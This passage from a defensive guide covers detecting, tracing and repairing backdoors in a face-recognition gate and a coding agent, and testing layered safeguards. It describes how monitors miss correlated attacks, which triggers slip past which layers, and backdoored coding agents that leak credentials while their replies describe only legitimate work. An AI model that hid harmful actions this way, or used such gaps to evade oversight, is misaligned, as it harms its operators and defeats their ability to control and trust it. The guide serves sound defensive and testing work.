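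This method would have two problems at the gate. In the sunglasses test, the repair lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, which would mean about 5,900 more errors a day. The repair also needs many triggered inputs. In most of the tests, 20% of live inputs carried a trigger, and the sunglasses repair needed more than about 4%. At the gate, 4% would be 4,000 triggered attempts a day, compared with 10 in the earlier example.

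With so few attempts, almost none of the quarantined images would contain a trigger. The treated sunglasses model was 3.7 points less accurate than the original, so the two must disagree on at least 3.7% of clean images, or 3,700 a day at the gate. The first 200 quarantined images would arrive within about an hour and a half and include, on average, fewer than one with a trigger. In 2020, Veldanda and colleagues suggested starting the repair only when the rate of disagreement rises, to catch an attacker who waits, but ten extra disagreements would not be noticeable among 3,700.

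Guards could improve the quarantine by keeping only photographs of people whom the model had definitely misidentified as someone with wide access rights. Even if they caught all ten attempts each day, collecting 200 photographs would take 20 days.

Newer methods need fewer captured inputs. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) separates each captured image into a clean picture and a trigger, alternately improving its estimate of each. The experiments used ten triggered images per attack, together with about 100 clean images and a generative network trained on similar pictures. The recovered triggers worked 96% of the time, compared with 45% for triggers extracted with Februus.

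A recovered trigger can also protect the system while engineers prepare a permanent repair. FIRE normally estimates the trigger's effect from flagged inputs, but Ahlers and colleagues also tested it with known triggers, which they added to 100 clean images. At the best layer for each attack, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of the model's normal accuracy on clean images in 10 of 21 cases, and the largest gap was 13.4 points.

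To repair the model permanently, engineers can use the recovered trigger for unlearning, as with Neural Cleanse. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) did this for models that match images with text, using triggers found by trigger inversion. This reduced one attack's average success rate from 98.5% to 7.6%, or about once in 13 attempts, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Tracing the attack to its source

Repairing the model does not stop the same person from poisoning the next one. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that starts from one wrong answer and finds the training examples responsible. Testing examples one at a time works poorly, because a backdoor usually depends on many of them together. The method instead rules out large groups of innocent examples:

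1. For each training example, calculate how the weights of the model's last layer would start to change if the model had to forget that example.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster, by training it to give every label the same probability on those examples and its usual answers on the rest.
4. Run the attack input through the copy. If the copy is at least as confident in the attacker's label as the original was, the forgotten cluster is innocent and can be set aside.
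5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no more can be ruled out.

In step 4, a cluster is innocent if

ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*)

where *x* is the attack input, *y* is the attacker's label, *F* is the original model, *F*⁻ is the copy and ℓ is a loss that falls as confidence in *y* rises. In one CIFAR-10 test the original loss averaged 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered it to 0.02, and forgetting the poisoned one raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence.

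In each of nine tests on images and malware, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned (precision), and it identified at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples (recall). One test used 762 photographs of ten people, with real eyeglasses as the trigger. Precision was 99.5%, recall was 97.1%, and the search took two minutes. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse found none of the poisoned photographs. With 2.6 million face photographs and a digital trigger, tracing took about three and a half hours on one graphics card.

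In the image tests with triggers, 10% of the training data was poisoned, so it is unclear how well the method would find the 50 poisoned photographs that were enough for Chen and colleagues' attack. The method still worked well when attackers tried to evade detection. Adding 10,000 harmless decoys to the face data lowered precision to 94.1%, but also cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

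The method can also show that poisoning was not the cause. If the wrong answer weakens whichever cluster the model forgets, investigators look for another explanation. In Shan and colleagues' tests on ordinary errors and adversarial examples, the method never misidentified poisoning as the cause.

The method requires the owner to have kept the exact attack input, the model's answer, the model, its training code and all of its training data. It also requires a separate, tamper-resistant record of who supplied each training example. The gate's owner can keep all of this. The coding agent's owner has the fine-tuning data but not the base model's training data. Nobody has shown that the method works on language models, and it does not cover attackers who edit the weights.

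In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, so no one has the full training set to search. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding the malicious participants.

Tracing results do not prove guilt. A skilled attacker might craft an input that makes the method trace the attack to an innocent supplier, and a labeller's account may have been used by someone else. Shan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

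### When an earlier version is no safer

Going back to the previous version of a model is quick, but it helps only if that version predates the backdoor:

| How the backdoor got in | Version to return to |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | One trained before the poisoned examples arrived |
| A backdoored base model or chat template | One built on a different base model or template |
| Altered training code or conversion software | One built before the alteration |
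| An edit to the stored weights | The signed original of the same version |
| Flipped bits in memory | The same version, reloaded on another machine |

Soon after an attack, the owner may not know which row applies. Running the captured input on every archived version of the model gives an early indication. If last month's version makes the same mistake, it probably has the same backdoor. A correct answer to one photograph is weak evidence that a version has no backdoor, so the test needs many photographs with the trigger.

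Old versions can have other weaknesses that the company has since fixed. If no old version is clearly safe, it is better to control the gate with a badge, a PIN and a guard than with an older model.

### Responding to a suspected backdoor

The owner should write down the procedure before an attack and decide who may shut the model down:

1. **Contain the attack.** Stop acting on the model's output, but leave its machine running.
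2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the machine's memory before any restart, along with the model files and the logs, and suspend automatic deletion.
3. **Restore the service** with a fallback or an earlier version that has passed tests with the captured trigger.
4. **Reproduce the trigger** on an isolated copy of the model.
5. **Trace the source**, and look up which other models used the same data, base model or software.
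6. **Repair the model.** Retraining without the suspect data is safer than trying to remove the backdoor.
7. **Retest it** with a full search for triggers as well as the known one.
8. **Notify** the people affected, the owners of related models, the supplier and, where the law requires it, the regulator.

For step 5, the recovered trigger is a good test for models trained on the same poisoned data but a poor one for models attacked separately, because the attacker may have used a different pattern. Cheng and colleagues compared applying recovered triggers directly with scanning for the same general type of trigger, using groups of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. The recovered triggers classified 55–83% of the models correctly, depending on the type of attack, while the scanners classified 88–98% correctly.

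Step 7 has to cover more than the known trigger because a backdoor may respond to others. Like FIRE, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) measures the average direction in which a trigger shifts the model's internal values for an image. In this paper, the shift leads into a "backdoor region". If a repair blocks the known trigger but leaves the region in place, another pattern might still shift images into it. After a repair, engineers can measure the direction again and search for other patterns that shift images the same way.

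### The procedure at the entry gate

Suppose the chief executive is abroad and gets a message that the gate has just let them in. The security team switches the gate to badges, PINs and guards, and looks for the intruder on site. Before anyone restarts the server, an engineer copies its memory. The weights in memory match the signed file, so nobody has changed the model since the company signed it.

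The saved photograph shows a contractor in unusual glasses. The team buys the same glasses and uses the gate's camera to photograph 30 volunteers with and without them. An isolated copy of the model identifies 27 of the volunteers as the chief executive when they wear the glasses, and none when they don't. The version from March does the same. The January version makes no such mistake in 30 photographs, but by the rule of 3 the glasses could still work up to 10% of the time. The team therefore uses the January version only together with badges and PINs.

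Tracing identifies 60 training photographs of various people labelled with the chief executive's name. Of these, 58 came from one labeller's account in February. Without such photographs, the explanation might have been that the model had simply learned to rely on glasses that the chief executive often wears. The company suspends the account and checks who was using it before accusing anyone.

The company then removes every photograph from that account, because the tracing method identifies only the photographs behind the observed attack and the labeller may have planted a second backdoor. It retrains the model from a trusted starting point and repeats all the checks. Its records show that the model in a car-park gate was trained on the same photographs, so the company repeats the process for that model.

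Guards also compare the badge photograph with the photographs saved from entries logged under the chief executive's name since February. They find two earlier intrusions and use the door logs to identify which rooms the contractor entered. If those rooms held personal data, the company may have to report a breach to the regulator within days.

An attack on the coding agent would leave more to clean up, because replacing the model does not undo what the agent has already done. The company would have to revoke every password and key the agent could read, and review all the code it had written since the backdoored version went into service.

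## Testing the whole defence

Operators have to test the assembled system, using backdoors planted for the purpose, because they cannot infer from each layer's published results how well the layers will work together. Many of those results come from small image datasets and from attackers who knew nothing about the defence, and two layers may miss the same attacks.

### How researchers test defences

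In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. Their conclusion says that 73% of the defences were evaluated only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but their introduction gives about the same figure without "only". The introduction's version seems more likely to be correct, because most of the papers used three datasets. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet.

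Only 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported running time. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, so readers often can't tell whether a defence stopped an attack by ruining the model.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, testing 15 defences (16 according to their abstract) with five attacks, three image datasets and four network architectures. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the average attack success rate under SCALE-UP, the screen that brightens images, rose from 48.6% to 84.3% as the poisoned share of the data rose from 0.5% to 20%. Part of this rise may be because a model usually learns a backdoor better from more examples. But SCALE-UP seems to have stopped few attacks at any poisoning rate. Averaged over those rates, attack success was about 68% with the screen and 74% with no defence, although the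 two averages may not cover exactly the same runs. When the model had no backdoor, its accuracy on clean images was 62.4% with the screen and about 80% without it.

BaDExpert also did much worse than in its developers' tests. Attack success averaged between 66.8% and 98.7% on CIFAR-100, depending on the poisoning rate, whereas the developers had reduced it to about 5% on CIFAR-10.

Defences that succeeded on a hard test sometimes failed on an easier one. Meta-Sift, which picks out clean training examples before training starts, kept attack success below 2% on ImageNet with a clean accuracy of about 71%, but clean accuracy on the smaller CIFAR-100 images was below 13%. Against another defence, a simple patch attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time. Chance also affected the results. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more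 than half of the defences.

These experiments covered only images, so they provide little evidence about the coding agent. Abad and colleagues also ran every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. An owner who tunes a screen on the entry gate's own photographs might get better results, but would have to measure them.

### When layers miss the same attacks

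Suppose screen A misses 10% of attacks and screen B misses 20%. From these rates alone, the share of attacks that gets past both could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It is 0% if each screen catches everything the other misses, 2% if their failures are independent, and 10% if B misses everything A misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate for two layers that judge the same input:

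*m*(both) = *m*(A) · *m*(B) + ρ · √[*m*(A)(1 − *m*(A)) · *m*(B)(1 − *m*(B))]

Here *m* is a miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is zero if they are independent. For screens A and B, the formula gives a combined miss rate of 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of only 0.3 raises this rate to 5.6%, almost three times the 2% found by multiplying the two miss rates.

Both layers miss the same attacks when they rely on the same assumption about triggers. STRIP and SCALE-UP, for example, both rely on the trigger overriding the rest of the image, which source-specific triggers often don't do. Suppose 8% of the attacks in a test use source-specific triggers and both screens miss all of them. Given their overall miss rates, A also misses about 2% of the other attacks and B about 13%. Even if those other misses are independent, 8.3% of all attacks get past both screens.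 An attacker who knows this would use only source-specific triggers and get past both screens every time.

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) showed this kind of shared failure in defences that look for poisoned examples by examining a model's internal values. These defences performed poorly against attacks designed to make poisoned examples blend in with clean ones, so combining two of them would add little protection.

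Layers that work in different ways can be more effective together than similar layers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters for agents' actions on 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% together with one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

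A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to its value to the whole defence. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under a stricter way of counting, but any three of the judges together already blocked everything the new rules caught. These tests did not include an adaptive attacker, who could write an action that matches no rule. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection outside the area they were written for.

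Layers are most useful together when each stops attacks that the other misses. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) analyses this for federated learning. One type of defence removes backdoors that change the shared model by more than δ₁, and another removes those that change it by less than δ₂. If δ₁ is 5 and δ₂ is 3, only backdoors that change the model by 3 to 5 can survive both. If δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁, no gap remains. *Hammer and Anvil* conjectures that such a pair exists but does not prove it.

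### How layers interfere with each other

Even a correct formula for two layers can fail on a working system, because layers usually run in sequence and one may change what the next receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They estimated from separate measurements of each safeguard that all seven together would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the actual figure was 83%. Their estimates of how many attacks would succeed were also too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

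A new layer can lower detection if it can overrule an earlier one. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) presents a monitor for agents in which a small classifier flags suspicious tool calls and a language model, the judge, then decides whether the user's request justifies them. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding a judge with 2 billion parameters kept detection at 100% and cut the false alarm rate to 1.73%. A judge with 0.8 billion parameters cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged.

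Software faults can also disable a layer. *The Price of Safety* (2026) wrapped four defences for an agent's memory around one another, which stopped one of them from reaching the stored data and made it fail on every question. A program crash revealed the fault, but a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result. For each layer, a test should therefore include at least one input that the layer is known to catch, to confirm that it is running.

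### Testing against an adaptive attacker

A defence that stops a fixed set of test attacks may still fail against a real attacker, who keeps changing the attack until something works. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a linear probe distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 93%, yet it blocked none of the prompts that an adaptive attacker had optimised. The attack had moved their scores into the range of harmless prompts. A guard model cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but it let through 19% of attacks from a different program that had one-thirtieth of the search budget. A backdoor attacker may have a further advantage because they can shape the model as well as the input.

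Many developers design the adaptive attacks on their own defences. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defence that relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Its developers built an attack that slows this learning. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and never with it. This is good evidence that the defence stops that attack, but someone trying to break the defence might look for a weakness its developers had not considered.

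Khilar tested increasingly capable attackers against the detector that reads a model's weights. The simplest attacker avoided changing the layers that the detector reads, and the most capable optimised the backdoor against the detector's formula. The two most capable attackers defeated the detector. An operator can use such a result to judge which attackers the detector is adequate against.

The owner should give this job to people who did not build the defence and will not be blamed if it fails. They need its full design, a fixed amount of time and computing power, and permission to change both the backdoor and the trigger. Whether they should also know its secrets depends on the likely attacker. Yi and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to know BEAT's secret probe. That assumption is reasonable for an outsider but less so for an employee who can read the configuration files.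 Testing once with the secrets hidden and once with them revealed shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

### A test plan for the coding agent

Ordinary benchmarks cannot replace such a test. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoored coding models that could score higher on standard benchmarks than the clean models they started from. Text returned by the agent's tools could trigger the backdoor, with a success rate of up to 96.2%, so the user's request could be innocent. Pallakonda and colleagues used the year in the system date as the trigger. Their agent sent out login credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, while its replies described only the legitimate work.

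The coding agent's owner could test the defence as follows, on isolated machines with dummy passwords:

1. Plant known backdoors in several copies of the model. Their action should be harmless, such as contacting a test server that the company runs. Train a control copy on the same data without the poisoned examples, to separate the effects of the backdoor from those of fine-tuning.
2. Include triggers and actions that each layer is likely to miss, as well as simple ones.
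3. Give the agent the same tasks with and without the trigger. Keep everything else the same, including the length of the files it reads.
4. Run each task through the system that will go live, including its sandbox, approval screen and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). Syros and colleagues could tie a backdoor to one harness, so a test in a different harness might never activate it.
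5. Repeat the tasks with every layer recording its verdict but blocking nothing. Otherwise, a layer that runs late never sees the attacks that an earlier one stopped, and the owner cannot tell which attacks both would have missed.
6. Let the separate team attack the full system.
7. Run ordinary tasks on the control copy, with the defence switched on and then off, to measure its costs when no backdoor is present.

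For step 2, the owner can start from the known weaknesses of each layer:

| Layer | Test case it is likely to miss | Layer that might still stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| BEAT | A trigger that makes the agent run a command but does not affect refusals | Sandbox |
| Source controls | A date, or a phrase in reviewed code | Tool-call monitor |
| Tool-call monitor | A hidden flaw in code that the user asked for | Code scanners and a developer's review |
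| Network limits | Data sent through a permitted server | Tool-call monitor |
| Developer approval | A harmful change with a reassuring summary | Code scanners |

Step 4 also requires a record of which model version answered each call. In Yang's study, an online service answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version of a judge from the one requested. An owner who does not log the version could approve an untested defence.

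Suppose the backdoored agent attempts the planted action in 285 of 300 triggered tasks. In the recording runs, the tool-call monitor misses 29 of these attempts and the network limits miss 57. If the failures were independent, about 6 attempts would get past both, but 21 do. According to the logs, 18 of the 21 sent data to a permitted code-hosting site, which the monitor treats as routine. The owner could stop those 18 by allowing uploads only to the company's own repositories, which would raise the share of harmful attempts prevented from 93% to 99%. The owner should confirm the improvement with new test cases, because the change was designed around the old ones.

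The owner should report the separate team's result alongside this figure rather than average the two. If the team gets data out in 12 of 50 attempts, the defence stops only 76% of attacks by people who have studied it, compared with 99% of the prepared attacks. The owner should also record what each successful attack did, since one stolen signing key can do more damage than ten unwanted edits to a test file.

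The results can depend on whether the owner counts a referral to a human reviewer as a catch. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions when referrals counted and 9.8% when they did not. The owner should count a referred action as stopped only if a developer, working at a normal pace, rejects it.

**Delays and false alarms without a backdoor.** Most deployed models probably have no backdoor, so delays and false alarms are the effects that the company will see every day. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor added an average of 0.52 seconds per tool call and had a false alarm rate of 1.73%. Over a task with 50 calls, the delay would total 26 seconds, which a developer would hardly notice. But if false alarms were independent, they would interrupt 58% of such tasks, which might lead the company to switch the monitor off. The monitor's 100% detection rate is less informative than it looks,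 because every malicious call in the test used the same command.

The owner should report the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly, the share that a false alarm interrupts, the time that the defence adds and the hours that developers spend on reviews. Testing several trained copies of the model shows how much the results vary by chance. The owner should repeat the test after any change to the model, the harness or the rules, though a smaller set of tasks may be enough for minor updates.

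### What the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, protection against poisoning will also become a legal duty. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose, so the owner of the gate or the coding agent would first have to check whether the article applies. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The measures must suit the circumstances and risks, but the article sets no maximum attack success rate.

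According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to these dates, partly because the technical standards were late.

iTeh Standards' draft standard *prEN 18282* covers cybersecurity for high-risk systems, including both kinds of poisoning. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, the EU had done this only for a standard on quality management.

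The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written about the Act as first proposed, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system and not directly to the models inside it. A clean scan of the model would therefore be only part of the evidence, alongside tests of the screens, permissions and recovery procedures around it.
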